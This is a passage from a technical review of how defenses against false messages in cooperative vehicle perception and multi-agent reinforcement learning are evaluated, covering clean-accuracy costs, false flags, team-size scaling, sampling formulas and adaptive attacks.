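| Quadrupled | 35.55% | 26.78% | 31.99% |

Quadrupling the penalty raised detection by 24 points, but it also raised false flags by 4.5 points before the attack and by 22 points during it. Counting only the false flags before the attack would therefore understate the harm to honest vehicles. The harsher penalty mostly lowered trust in all vehicles, since MATE flagged attackers only slightly more often than the honest vehicles around them at every setting.

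A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve evaluates a trust score without depending on one choice of threshold. It plots the share of attackers flagged against the share of honest vehicles flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker has a lower trust score than a randomly chosen honest vehicle. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

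For the spoofing attack above, MATE's AUC was 0.531 and SABER's was 0.958, so no threshold would have let MATE reliably separate attackers from honest vehicles. In the single-object PGD removal cases, the AUCs were fairly close, at 0.784 for MATE and 0.819 for SABER, but MATE flagged about 20 times as many honest vehicles as SABER. Much of that difference in flagged vehicles comes from the researchers' choice of thresholds. With a lower threshold, MATE would have flagged fewer honest vehicles and caught fewer attackers.

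AUC also counts parts of the curve that nobody would use, such as thresholds that reject half of all honest vehicles. Comparing defenses at the same tolerable false rejection rate is more useful. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports how many attacks each defense detects at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Another option is to fix the detection rate. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of SABER to see what each contributed, they required every version to detect at least 90 percent of both removal and spoofing attacks, then compared false flags.

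To measure how much a defense reduces performance when there is no attack, the evaluator should set its threshold on attack-free scenes. The honest vehicles in an ROC curve usually come from scenes that also contain an attacker, where their scores may differ. For example, LUCIA's false rejection rate is 3.27 percent under SOMBRA, an eighth of its rate before the attack. To compare defenses fairly, the evaluator could choose each threshold so that every defense flags the same share of vehicles in attack-free scenes, then compare detection and AP on a separate set of scenes.

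### Attack-free accuracy with the defense on

Few of the 2026 papers report AP with a defense switched on and no attacker. Lin et al. include a no-attack row in their main results, but the entries for both defenses are dashes. He et al. report that, with no attack or defense, AP is 0.91 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.74 at 0.7, with 0.87 false detections per frame. All their scores with a defense come from runs with an attack.

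The trust-poisoning study by Liu and colleagues is a useful exception because it includes baseline runs of each defense without an attack. One defense, MADE, compares a sender's features and detections with the ego vehicle's and drops outliers from that frame. The losses in AP without an attack, shown below, are the undefended AP minus the defended AP, assuming that both sets of runs use the same scenes. The flag rate is for one designated honest vehicle per scene.

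| Detector and fusion | Defense | Undefended AP | Defended AP | Clean cost | Honest vehicle flagged | Loss if always excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, attentive fusion | LUCIA | 88.60 | 80.84 | 7.76 | 31.74% | 10.61 |
| PointPillars, attentive fusion | MADE | 88.60 | 87.43 | 1.17 | 9.89% | 10.61 |
| PointPillars, Where2comm | LUCIA | 84.74 | 78.64 | 6.10 | 36.56% | 9.53 |
| PointPillars, Where2comm | MADE | 84.74 | 83.37 | 1.37 | 9.86% | 9.53 |
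| PointPillars, late fusion | MATE | 85.83 | 87.14 | −1.31 | 12.93% | 10.39 |
| PIXOR, late fusion | MATE | 66.56 | 76.98 | −10.42 | 19.73% | 4.83 |

Even without an attack, LUCIA loses a lot of AP, about two thirds or more of what the team would lose by excluding one vehicle from every frame. LUCIA flagged the honest vehicle more often with Where2comm than with attentive fusion but lost less AP with Where2comm, so the flag rate doesn't correctly rank the two cases by AP loss.

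MADE removes a flagged vehicle completely, so its flags closely affect accuracy. With attentive fusion, excluding the designated vehicle in 9.89 percent of frames should lower accuracy by about 0.0989 × 10.61 = 1.05 points, and the measured loss was 1.17. With Where2comm, the same calculation gives 0.94 points, and the measured loss was 1.37. MADE may also have flagged other honest vehicles, which would account for the difference.

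The same calculation underestimates LUCIA's loss with attentive fusion, predicting 3.4 points when the measured loss is 7.76. LUCIA uses its trust scores as continuous weights, but a vehicle counts as flagged only when its score falls below 0.1. A vehicle with a score of 0.3 therefore counts as accepted, even though the fusion step gives its data little weight.

In a second experiment, removing flags again didn't restore all the accuracy. An added step called TrustReflect has each vehicle run the defense on its own perception and mark doubtful areas, which the trust calculation then skips. In attack-free scenes with attentive fusion, this reduced LUCIA's flag rate from 31.74 to 9.42 percent, but AP rose by only 2.11 points, about a quarter of the AP lost to the defense in these scenes.

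Where MATE improved accuracy, a gain of more than 10 points is hard to attribute to better judgments about honest vehicles. MATE also estimates whether each tracked object is real, so it may have removed false detections that simple late fusion keeps. PIXOR's low score without a defense left plenty of room for this kind of improvement. To isolate the effect of distrusting vehicles, an evaluator could keep MATE's object tracking and set every vehicle's trust to 1.

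The study has no score for the ego vehicle alone, so we can't calculate the share of the communication gain lost.

### What recovery percentages include

Papers that lack an attack-free run often report how much accuracy a defense restores under attack. The abstract of *All Vehicles Can Lie* puts PRBI's recovery at "between 79.4% and 86.9% of pre-attack levels". According to the results themselves, these are shares of the *lost* AP that PRBI recovered, averaged over two IoU thresholds:

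$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_D - A_U}{S_U - A_U}.$$

The difference matters because escaping the attack raises the formula's result, and the ego vehicle could escape by ignoring all the other vehicles. In these tests, two of five vehicles were attackers. With the V2VNet fusion network and an IoU threshold of 0.5, AP was 80.73 when all vehicles were honest and 56.35 for a vehicle alone, so communication added 24.38 points.

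| Attack | Undefended AP | AP with PRBI | Lost AP recovered | Recovery from ignoring everyone | Share of communication gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.02 | 68.93 | 81% | 62% | 48% |
| BIM | 13.51 | 68.76 | 82% | 64% | 49% |
| C&W | 10.68 | 71.87 | 87% | 65% | 36% |

The basic iterative method (BIM) is an attack similar to PGD. Against both, PRBI recovered more than 80 percent of the AP that the attack removed but still lost about half of the AP gained from communication. Averaged over the three attacks with this fusion network, PRBI lost 45 percent of that gain, compared with 51 percent for PASAC and 68 percent for ROBOSAC.

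Very little of PRBI's 9 to 12 point shortfall would probably occur without an attack, since PRBI uses every message until an alarm. The shortfall more likely comes from losing two vehicles' information, wrongly rejecting honest vehicles, and the frames PRBI needs to identify the attackers. An ideal run with only the honest vehicles would show how much each matters, but the paper doesn't include one.

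When the attackers sent false data only in every fifth frame, AP was 73.52, still 7.21 points below the score with all vehicles honest. Most messages in that test were true, so much of this loss probably comes from PRBI continuing to exclude vehicles after identifying them as attackers.

Lin and colleagues report an ideal run in which only the attacker is rejected, so we can isolate the loss from wrongly rejecting honest vehicles. On OPV2V, AP at the 0.7 threshold was 0.85 with everyone honest and 0.80 in the ideal run, so losing the attacker's view lowered AP by 0.05. Against PGD and two other attacks, ROBOSAC never accepted the attacker, but its AP was only 0.76. The further loss of 0.04 must therefore come from honest messages it didn't use. At the 0.5 threshold, this loss was just 0.01, which suggests that honest teammates mattered more for placing boxes precisely than for finding objects.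 An evaluator who reports only AP at 0.5 could miss most of the loss.

The same method can also show when perfect recovery means little. Lin and colleagues' defense, STTrust, reached 100 percent recovery on V2V4Real, a real-road dataset with two vehicles. If one of the two is the attacker, a perfect defense leaves the ego vehicle alone, so a rule that rejected every message would also score 100 percent. Communication also hardly helped in this test. AP at the 0.5 threshold was 0.53 with both vehicles honest, compared with 0.51 and 0.55 for the ego vehicle alone in two of the paper's experiments. STTrust's results on OPV2V, with an AP of 0.88 against an ideal 0.89, are better evidence that it keeps honest teammates.

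### From one false flag to many lost messages

The accuracy lost to a false flag depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a defense has a fixed, independent chance of wrongly flagging an honest vehicle in each frame. The table shows the share of the vehicle's messages lost over 100 frames under different rules.

| Chance of a false flag per frame | Rejected for that frame only | Rejected until four frames have passed | Rejected permanently |
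|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 18.5% | 81% |

Real errors tend to cluster, for example while a truck blocks one vehicle's view, so permanent exclusion would usually do less damage than the table indicates. But if the defense never readmits a rejected vehicle, a false rejection rate measured on single frames can greatly understate the loss.

Permanently excluding suspected attackers can also help if the first decision is right. Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC with a stable team, in which the ego vehicle finds reliable teammates in the first few frames and then ignores the identified attackers, and with a changing team, in which it has to check again in every frame. AP was 78.8 for the stable team and 77.5 for the changing one. Each new check can fail, so deciding early can preserve honest messages as well as save computing time. The test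 used one scene of 100 frames, which is too little to show how often an early mistake would exclude a useful vehicle.

STTrust combines temporary and permanent exclusion. It compares each vehicle's messages over time and classes the evidence as good, mildly suspicious or strongly suspicious. A new vehicle starts with zero trust and needs five good observations in a row before the ego vehicle uses its messages. Even without an attack, the ego vehicle therefore loses the early messages of every honest newcomer, which matters most for vehicles that pass by quickly. One strongly suspicious observation, or two mildly suspicious ones among the last 11, suspends an accepted vehicle. The suspended vehicle needs at least four good observations in a row, and enough trust, before the ego vehicle uses its messages again.

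Under these rules, an honest vehicle that looks strongly suspicious in a random 2 percent of frames would lose at least 8 percent of its messages. STTrust can also blacklist a vehicle permanently, but with the published settings it does so only if at least 9 of the vehicle's last 11 observations were strongly suspicious. A brief error is unlikely to cause that, but a badly calibrated sensor might, and excluding that vehicle could improve AP.

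Gradually discounting a distrusted vehicle's data avoids an abrupt loss of accuracy. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) presents MATE as a way to recover from attacks as well as detect them, because it carries trust forward from frame to frame and revises it with new evidence. When Liu and colleagues deleted one vehicle's detection of a single object, MATE's trust in that vehicle fell below the threshold in 98.31 percent of cases. AP was still 84.45, less than 3 points below the attack-free score, because low trust reduced the vehicle's influence without removing it. Excluding the vehicle completely would have lowered AP by about 10 points.

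Discounting has its own clean cost, which flags may not reveal. He and colleagues prefer it to hard filtering because it keeps useful observations from partly reliable vehicles. Yet GLST's formulas discount an honest teammate even in the simplest case. GLST adds up three trust scores, with weights of 0.3 for overall agreement, 0.5 for agreement in important areas and 0.2 for similar structure. Each score depends on a vehicle's disagreement *divided by the largest disagreement in the team*. If the ego vehicle has only one teammate, that teammate's disagreement is always the largest, however small it is. The trust scores are then

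$$t_{\text{ego}} = 0.7, \qquad t_{\text{teammate}} = 0.5e^{-\beta_l} + 0.2e^{-\beta_s},$$

where $\beta_l$ and $\beta_s$ set how sharply trust falls with disagreement. With both set to 1, the teammate gets 37 percent of the ego vehicle's weight, whether its message agrees almost perfectly or hardly at all. The fusion network then applies its own weights as well, so the effect on AP is hard to predict, but an attack-free run with GLST on would measure it directly.

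In every frame, SABER moves its record for a disputed object a small step back toward the starting level, so a mistaken accusation weakens even without new evidence. With a step of 10 percent, the accusation would lose half its weight in about seven frames. The published tests can't show how well this works over a longer drive, because the researchers reset all trust histories at the start of each 30-frame window, and the pre-attack false rejection rate covers only the first ten frames. When vehicles shared object lists and an attacker hid one object, SABER's false rejection rate rose from 3.07 percent after five frames of attack to 6.76 percent after 20. The attack may have caused some of this increase, but mistakes may also accumulate faster than they fade. An attack-free run of several hundred frames, with AP and trust recorded in each one, could show whether mistakes accumulate without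 an attack.

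## How the loss changes with team size

Most of the experiments described so far used teams of three to ten agents. Whether a larger team loses more to the same defense depends on how the number of compromised agents grows with the team. In a team of vehicles, that number stays at two if an attacker has to break into each vehicle separately and can manage only two, but it grows in proportion to the team if a flaw in one manufacturer's software exposes a quarter of all vehicles. Anyone who claims that a defense scales well has to specify which case they assume.

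### Subset voting

AME requires fully honest subsets to outnumber subsets with a corrupted message. Let $M = N-1$ be the number of messages an agent receives. If a share $c$ of them is corrupted and the team is large, a random subset of $k$ messages is fully honest with probability of about $(1-c)^k$. This exceeds one half when

$$k < \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-c)}.$$

The limit on how many messages each vote can combine does not depend on team size. For a corrupted share of 25 percent, the limit is 2.4, so each vote combines two messages whether the agent receives 8 or 100.

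With a fixed number of attackers $C$, a random subset leaves out any given attacker with probability $1-k/M$. It leaves out all of them with probability of about $(1-k/M)^C$, which gives

$$\frac{k}{M} < 1 - 2^{-1/C}.$$

With two attackers, each vote can combine at most 29.3 percent of the messages, which allows 2 out of 8 or 29 out of 100.

The table gives exact values from AME's condition. "Witnesses needed" is the number of teammates who must report a fact for more than half of the votes to include it.

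| Messages received | Two attackers: messages per vote | Witnesses needed | 25% attackers: messages per vote | Witnesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 29 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

With nine agents and $k=2$, one teammate's message is in 7 of the 28 subsets, while two attackers can affect 13, so the seven votes that include the message can't certify a decision on their own. A larger team doesn't help, because $C$ attackers can always affect at least as many votes as one teammate does. The votes that include a fact can certify a decision only if the fact has at least $C+1$ witnesses.

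As a team grows, the number of witnesses to a fact depends on where the new agents go. If they crowd into the same area, a fact that three of eight teammates could see may have 30 or more witnesses among 100. If the team spreads out to search a larger area, the same fact still has about three witnesses. In that case, with a fixed share of attackers, AME would lose a report in the large team that it would have used in the small one.

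The problem remains even with complete overlap. In a version of InventoryManager where every distributor sees the same number of buyers and estimates demand by averaging, using all of 100 incoming messages would leave 10 percent of the error a distributor makes alone. If AME averaged its votes, it would leave 10.2 percent at $k=29$ but 34 percent at $k=2$. Each vote at $k=2$ gives a third of the weight to the distributor's own noisy observation, and averaging more such votes can't reduce that noise. With the nine messages of the original task, the gap at $k=2$ would be much smaller, with 40 percent of the error left by averaging votes and 32 percent by using all the messages.

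### Consensus sampling

ROBOSAC's formula for the group size depends on the attacker share, the target probability and the number of samplings, but not on team size. For a 20 percent attacker share, a target of 99 percent and seven samplings, the group size is three. The ego vehicle therefore uses three honest teammates whether the team has four of them or 40.

Larger groups quickly become impractical. If ten of the vehicle's 50 teammates are attackers, a random group of 20 has only a 0.29 percent chance of containing no attacker, so the vehicle would need about 1,570 samplings to find an honest group with 99 percent probability. If only one of the 50 is an attacker, seven samplings are enough for groups of 25. As with AME, the vehicle can use a roughly constant share of the team as it grows if the number of attackers stays fixed, but only a constant number of teammates if the attackers'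 share stays fixed.

### When the ignored views add little

Ignoring 37 honest vehicles may reduce accuracy very little if the other three have already seen everything. Suppose no one attacks, an object is hidden from the ego vehicle, and each teammate has the same independent chance of seeing it.

| Chance that a given teammate sees the object | At least one of 3 sees it | At least one of 5 | At least one of 50 |
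|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 96.9% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 99.5% |

Using three teammates lowers accuracy on the easily seen object by 9 points in the small team and by at most 12.5 points in any team. On the hard-to-see object, the loss grows with team size, from 14 points to 72. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost the same as teams grow, even while the loss on hard-to-see objects becomes severe.

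Published measurements mostly show diminishing returns from adding teammates. In the ROBOSAC scene, going from three honest teammates to five added 3.3 AP. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) found that improvement levels off after the first two or three helper vehicles. But an algorithm chose those helpers for their usefulness, while ROBOSAC picks its group at random, so ROBOSAC may need more teammates to reach the same level.

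*Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) measured the share of surrounding vehicles that an ego vehicle is aware of, at distances of up to 300 meters. Awareness exceeded 88 percent when 30 percent of vehicles were connected and 97 percent when half were. If half of all vehicles are connected and a defense ignores a random two-fifths of them, the effective share falls to 30 percent, so awareness would drop by roughly 9 points. These figures assume accurate sensors and positioning. With very noisy sensors, awareness reached only about 80 percent even at the highest share of connected vehicles.

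In some benchmarks, teammates' views overlap so much that losing one teammate barely changes the score. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, used V2X-Sim, the simulated dataset on which Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC. Removing all partners lowered AP from 94.8 to 88.4, but removing only the roadside sensor unit lowered it by 0.1 points. About a quarter of the monitored area was visible only to that unit, but that quarter contained only 5.8 percent of the area that labeled objects occupied. Beyond 30 meters from the ego vehicle, the unit contributed 1.2 points.

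Even with overlap, some defenses lower a team's performance. Zhao and colleagues also tested two trust gates, which lowered AP to 81.5 and 73.7. They attribute the drop to the gates suppressing useful information from honest agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because a vehicle that ignored all other agents would still have scored 88.4. The gates may have given the fusion network inputs unlike its training data.

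### The sampling formula in small teams

Teams on real roads are still small. In one part of V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles and roadside units, Zhao and colleagues counted zero to three partners within 70 meters of the ego vehicle. ROBOSAC's assumption of independent draws causes the largest errors in teams of this size.

Suppose two of five teammates are attackers and the vehicle wants a group of three. The formula gives a $0.6^3 = 0.216$ chance that a group is honest. But only one of the ten possible groups contains all three honest teammates, so the true chance is 0.10. The formula calls for 19 samplings to reach 99 percent, and the actual chance of success is

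$$1 - 0.9^{19} = 0.86.$$

Li and colleagues measured exactly 86 percent. Reaching 99 percent would take 44 samplings.

Their average number of draws is further evidence for the correction. They let the vehicle keep drawing until a group passed the agreement test.

| Attackers among five teammates | Group size | Average draws, by the formula | Average draws, counting groups | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
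| 1 | 3 | 1.95 | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.44 | 5 | 4.89 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.63 | 10 | 10.36 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.25 | 10 | 8.29 |

The close match also suggests that the agreement test rarely rejected an honest group in this scene, since false rejections would have raised the averages. However, the test could also have accepted some corrupted groups, which would have lowered the averages and offset the effect of false rejections.

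The error comes from RANSAC, the method for fitting models to data with outliers that inspired ROBOSAC. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, trace it to the original 1981 paper and find it in the vast majority of later versions. For $n$ items with an honest share $q$ and groups of $s$, the exact probability is

$$\frac{\binom{qn}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}},$$

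which is always below $q^s$ unless $s=1$ or every item is honest. In one of their tests, fitting ellipses to 100 points of which 20 were valid, the exact formula called for 49 percent more samplings and raised the accuracy score by 6 percent. They advise against simply raising the target probability, because that wastes samplings on easy cases.

The safety of the approximation depends on how small the group is compared with the team, so a large team alone doesn't make it safe. For example, with one attacker among 50 teammates and seven samplings, ROBOSAC's formula allows groups of 36, and those seven draws would succeed 90 percent of the time.

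Small teams also allow an easy improvement: not testing the same group twice. In the case with ten possible groups, one frame took 39 draws, so the vehicle must have tested some groups more than once. Without repeats, it would need at most ten draws and 5.5 on average.

### Computation as a source of lost performance

A defense that runs out of time also loses honest information. On the graphics card Li and colleagues used, detection took 17 ms with the ego vehicle's data alone and 27 ms with a group's data. Their sensors record five frames per second, which leaves 200 ms per frame, and they conclude that this is enough time to sample seven groups. Seven group detections take 189 ms, but the detection with the ego vehicle's data alone brings the total to 206 ms, so strictly only six fit.

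When two of five teammates are attackers, just one group of three is entirely honest, and the vehicle has only a 52 percent chance of finding it in seven random samplings. If the vehicle scores 78.0 AP when it finds that group and 63.5 when it falls back on its own view, it averages about 71. Testing seven different groups, instead of allowing repeats, would raise the success rate to 70 percent and the average to about 73.7, with no extra computation.

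Li and colleagues also found that comparing each group's result with the previous frame's output, instead of a new solo detection, raised the speed from 14.2 to 19.2 frames per second but lowered AP from 77.5 to 75.8.

AP normally doesn't measure the accuracy lost when results arrive late, because evaluators compare the boxes with where objects were when the sensors recorded the frame. A 4.5-meter car traveling at 50 km/h moves 75 cm during two extra joint passes. That shift alone lowers the IoU between a perfect box and the car's new position to 0.71, and after 200 ms the IoU is 0.24. A tracker can predict some of this motion, but evaluators who want to include delay should score the boxes against objects' positions when the result becomes available.

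The main problem for AME is the number of message subsets, because it runs the policy once for each. Sun and colleagues consider this number generally small, since ten agents with $k=2$ need only 36 runs. Their policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units, so thousands of runs would also be manageable, such as the 4,950 needed for $k=2$ when a quarter of 100 messages are corrupted. But with two attackers, the largest permitted $k$ requires 15,504 runs for 20 messages, 2.3 billion for 40 and about $10^{25}$ for 100. AME therefore can't run every subset when a large team has few attackers, which is when it could use the most honest information.

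Their solution is to vote over a random sample of subsets. The certificate then holds only with some probability, and keeping that probability high requires a smaller $k$. Take 100 messages, two attackers, continuous actions and a sample of 101 subsets:

| Messages per vote | Chance that honest subsets form a majority in one step | Chance that they do so in all 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 52% | Practically zero |
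| 21 | 99.4% | 29% |
| 17 | More than 99.99% | 99% |

Keeping a 99 percent guarantee over a 200-step FoodCollector episode would lower the messages per vote from 29 to 17, only because computation is limited. Sun and colleagues criticize an earlier defense because its guarantee is only probabilistic at each step and weakens over an episode, but their partial sampling has the same problem. The agent may still perform well without the guarantee, as it did in their tests with few subsets.

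PASAC, the group-splitting method in *CP-Guard*, starts with two checks regardless of team size and adds two more for each group of two or more vehicles that fails. With five teammates and a test that makes no errors, the expected number of checks is 4.8, 6.6, 7.6 and 8 for one, two, three and four attackers. The published averages are nearly identical, at 4.79, 6.60, 7.59 and 8.00. They therefore measure how many splits the method needs, but give little evidence of how often a real test wrongly rejects honest groups and causes more splits.

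The same calculation for 100 teammates gives about 13 checks with one attacker and 112 with 20, compared with 100 for testing every teammate separately. *CP-Guard* says the number of checks is far below the number of agents. This is true for a few attackers, but not when attackers are a fixed 20 percent of teammates, unless the vehicle stops checking once it has enough honest teammates. At 27 ms each, 112 checks would take three seconds.

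PRBI usually runs only two checks per frame. The average was 2.5 in the five-vehicle tests in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, because the first frame of an attack sometimes needs more. With a larger team, PRBI needs more frames to converge rather than more checks per frame. The paper reports about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20, or about 20 seconds and up to 100 seconds at five frames per second.

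The formula for PRBI's estimate explains the growth. Each of the $n-k$ honest vehicles, where $k$ is now the number of attackers, must earn at least one credit before PRBI can clear it. The estimate can't reach $k$ with that many credits until the number of rounds is at least

$$T = 2^k\,\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

This gives a minimum of 1.6 to 3.2 rounds for five vehicles, and the measured averages were 2.25 to 4.27 frames. With ten attackers among 20 vehicles, the minimum is 512 rounds. With two attackers, it stays below four rounds for a team of any size, although other parts of the method can still slow it down. Until PRBI converges, the ego vehicle collaborates only with vehicles that have passed a check, so an honest vehicle that hasn't yet passed one contributes nothing.

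### An experiment that varies only team size

The scaling results for AME and ROBOSAC are derived, not measured. Sun and colleagues tested AME's reward only with nine and ten agents, and Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC with five teammates. The longer PRBI runs and the *CP-Guard* counts for up to 100 agents give numbers of checks or frames, not accuracy. The small-team correction is the best-supported result because it predicts published success rates and numbers of draws.

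Adding agents to an existing task would also change the task. In FoodCollector, each new agent brings its own food and makes everyone's observation longer. In InventoryManager, each of 100 distributors would see about three of the 300 buyers instead of 30, so an evaluator would have to add buyers in proportion.

Sorting existing driving frames by the number of partners doesn't solve this either. Zhao and colleagues first found that a roadside unit added 17 times as much accuracy in frames without other connected vehicles as in frames with them. But objects in the frames without other connected vehicles were on average 12 meters farther away. The ratio fell to 3.3 for the same model with a broader set of scenes, and to 1.7 within the one scene that contained both kinds of frames.

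A better method is to keep the scene fixed and vary which vehicles may communicate. *Multi-V2X* (Li and Pei, 2024) equips most of the cars in several simulated towns with sensors, so an evaluator can treat any of them as ordinary traffic. Up to 31 agents are in range at once, compared with at most six in OPV2V. The paper's own benchmark uses a dataset with 10 percent of vehicles connected and limits the ego vehicle to four random partners, so an evaluator would have to remove that limit to test larger teams.

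The teams should also be nested, so that every vehicle connected in a smaller team stays connected in the larger ones. *CoopDistill* (2026), a study of cooperative driving, does this for a roundabout, using the same layouts with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of vehicles connected. The evaluator should report the actual numbers, because rounding can make the real share differ from the target. With five vehicles, for example, a target of 25 percent connects one vehicle, or 20 percent.

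A suitable experiment could use 4, 8, 16 and 28 teammates in the same frames. One series would set the defense for one attacker at every team size, and the other would set it for 1, 2, 4 and 7 attackers as the team grows. Both series start with the same setting, so any later difference comes from the number of attackers the defense is set for. The performance lost to the defense when there is no attack can be measured without any attackers present. The ego vehicle's score without teammates should be identical at every team size, which helps check that the scene hasn't changed.

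The detector should train on teams of all these sizes. Otherwise the undefended score may fall in large teams because the network has never fused 28 messages, and the loss from the defense will look smaller than it is. The evaluator should also add vehicles in several random orders, since the first few may happen to have the best views. If the evaluator retrains the detector for each size, measuring small differences also requires several training runs, since Zhao and colleagues got 40.3 and 39.0 from two runs of the same method.

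Each defense should run once with a realistic time limit and once without, to separate honest messages lost to the budget from those lost to slow computation. The evaluator should also group objects by how many teammates can see them. If the derivations are right, the loss on objects that only a few teammates can see will grow with team size when the share of attackers is fixed, even if overall AP hardly changes.

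## Testing with attacks built against the defense

An evaluator judging a defense needs to know which attacks it stops as well as how much performance the team loses when there is no attack. A filter that accepts every message causes no such loss but gives no protection, while a team that ignores every message is safe from false ones but loses the whole benefit of communicating. An evaluator needs the team's score under attack to place a real defense between these extremes. That score depends heavily on what the attacker knew about the defense and how hard it tried to get past it.

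### Four kinds of attack test

| Test | What the attacker tries to do | What the attack takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing in particular | Neither the network nor the defense |
| Attack on the undefended model | Cause errors in the detector or policy | The network only |
| Attack learned against the victim's reward | Lower the total reward of an episode | Whatever was running while the attacker trained |
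| Adaptive attack | Harm the defended team | The network and the defense together |

Random noise is usually the weakest test. Xue and colleagues attacked teams that used CommNet, an early method for learned communication, in two versions of Predator Prey. The untrained attacker sent messages that were little more than noise, and the team's return hardly fell. After training, the attacker lowered the return by 40 percent in one version and 33 percent in the other.

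Attacks such as FGSM and PGD are often computed on the undefended network, which tests whether the defense stops an attacker who doesn't know it is there. An attacker that learns from the victim's reward can also plan for later steps, but its attack is adaptive only if the defense was running during its training.

The damage also depends on the attacker's goal. *Finding the Weakest Link* compared attacks on undefended teams. One team, in a large version of Traffic Junction, scored −28.2 without an attack. Attacks that only tried to make the victim choose a different action lowered the score to about −31, while attacks that steered the victim toward harmful actions lowered it to between −152 and −228. One of the older attacks changed the victim's action at every step it targeted, but the score fell only to about −29, so the share of changed actions is a poor measure of harm. In one version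 of Predator Prey, however, attacks that only tried to change the victim's action did slightly more damage than the others.

Some attacks improved performance. In a navigation task, attacking a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2.0, apparently because the agents had not learned the task well. A good score under attack can therefore reflect a poor policy rather than a strong defense. More frequent attacks also didn't always do more damage. In Traffic Junction, one attack lowered the score to −218 when it targeted half of the steps, but only to −178 when it targeted three quarters.

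The new attack in *Finding the Weakest Link* did the most damage in half of the 30 scenarios, averaging 42 percent more than older attacks, but other attacks were more damaging in the rest. An evaluator therefore needs to test even a single defense against several attacks.

The message format also made a large difference. In the large Traffic Junction task, the worst score under attack was −261 for a team that shared full observations and −33 for a team that sent two symbols from a vocabulary of four. Without an attack, the two teams scored similarly in this task, but in navigation the team with short messages scored only 0.68 and the other scored 1.56. A restrictive message format may therefore work as a defense but reduce performance without an attack in some tasks, although the two teams also differed in how they learned to communicate.

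### What papers mean by "adaptive"

Researchers use the word "adaptive" for different kinds of attack. Sun and colleagues use it for an attacker trained to minimize the victim's reward. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, use it for an attack that adjusts to whatever information the vehicles share and needs no knowledge of the particular defense. The attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* adapts to changing traffic. The most useful meaning for judging a defense is that of Xue and colleagues, whose adaptive attacker knows about the finished filter and changes its strategy to beat it.

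"White-box" is also ambiguous. Sun and colleagues first define a white-box attacker as one that knows the victim's policy, but later call their learned attacker white-box because it knows the victim's reward. A description of how the attack was trained is more reliable than either label.

### Was the defense running when the attack was designed?

| Defense | Attacks in the original tests | Did the attack take the defense into account? |
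|---|---|---|
| AME | Random or rearranged messages, attackers trained to lower the victim's reward | Probably, for the trained attackers |
| ADMAC | Gaussian noise, best of ten random messages, FGSM, PGD | Unclear |
| ROBOSAC | Standard attacks such as PGD and C&W | They target the detector, not the agreement test |
| R-MACRL | Attackers trained before and after the filter | Yes |

For AME, the simple attackers filled each message with random extreme values or, in InventoryManager, shuffled or reversed the demand figures. The learned attackers' reward was the negative of the victim's. Sun and colleagues consider this a worst-case attack. The natural reading is that the victim was already voting over subsets while the attackers trained, but they don't state this outright. If the attackers had trained against an undefended agent, AME's good results would be much less impressive.

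Even if the defense was running, a stronger attack may exist. Each attacker chose its messages from its own observations, so it didn't know exactly what the victim saw. In InventoryManager, its false report also had to add up to the number of requests it had received. And reinforcement learning can converge on a mediocre strategy.

Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC mainly with attacks that try to make the victim's best action less likely. In ADMAC, a message $m$ adds $w(m)f(m)$ to the agent's preferences, where $f$ is what the message recommends and $w$ is its estimated reliability. Changing the message therefore has two effects:

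$$\frac{\partial (wf)}{\partial m} = w\frac{\partial f}{\partial m} + f\frac{\partial w}{\partial m}.$$

The first term describes how the recommendation changes, and the second how the receiver's trust changes. An attack that treats $w$ as fixed can't learn which false messages look reliable. The paper defines the attack's goal in terms of the final action, which suggests that both terms count, but it doesn't say whether the gradients pass through the reliability estimator.

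The estimator had also trained on random messages and on a gradient attack with the same goal as the main test attacks. Yu and colleagues point out that the test attacks compute their messages differently, so the estimator had not seen those messages before. The main attacks still don't test how well it handles an attacker with a different goal. ADMAC also did well against attacks that change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, but both goals concern only the next action. The Traffic Junction results above suggest that an attacker trained on the length of the whole episode could do more harm.

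The same gradient attack may also be much weaker against one defense than another. AME counts votes, and a tiny change to a message usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient usually can't guide the attacker's search. A defense may survive such an attack only because the search failed. A learned attacker, or one that compares many complete messages, avoids this problem.

ROBOSAC's standard tests use attacks that cause as many detection errors as possible. These attacks fit Li and colleagues' assumption that an attack visibly changes the detector's output. An adaptive test would have to include errors that are too small to fail the agreement test but still matter for driving.

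### Training the filter and attacker against each other

Xue and colleagues ran the clearest adaptive test of these four defenses. They first trained a message filter against a fixed attacker, and the team recovered most of its lost return. When they then froze the filter and trained the attacker against it, the return fell by around 30 percent in one version of Predator Prey and 20 percent in the other, compared with 40 and 33 percent without a filter. On this rough comparison, the filter prevented only 25 to 39 percent of the damage once the attacker had adapted. The true share may be higher, because the researchers stopped training the first attacker when the undefended team's return fell to a preset level.

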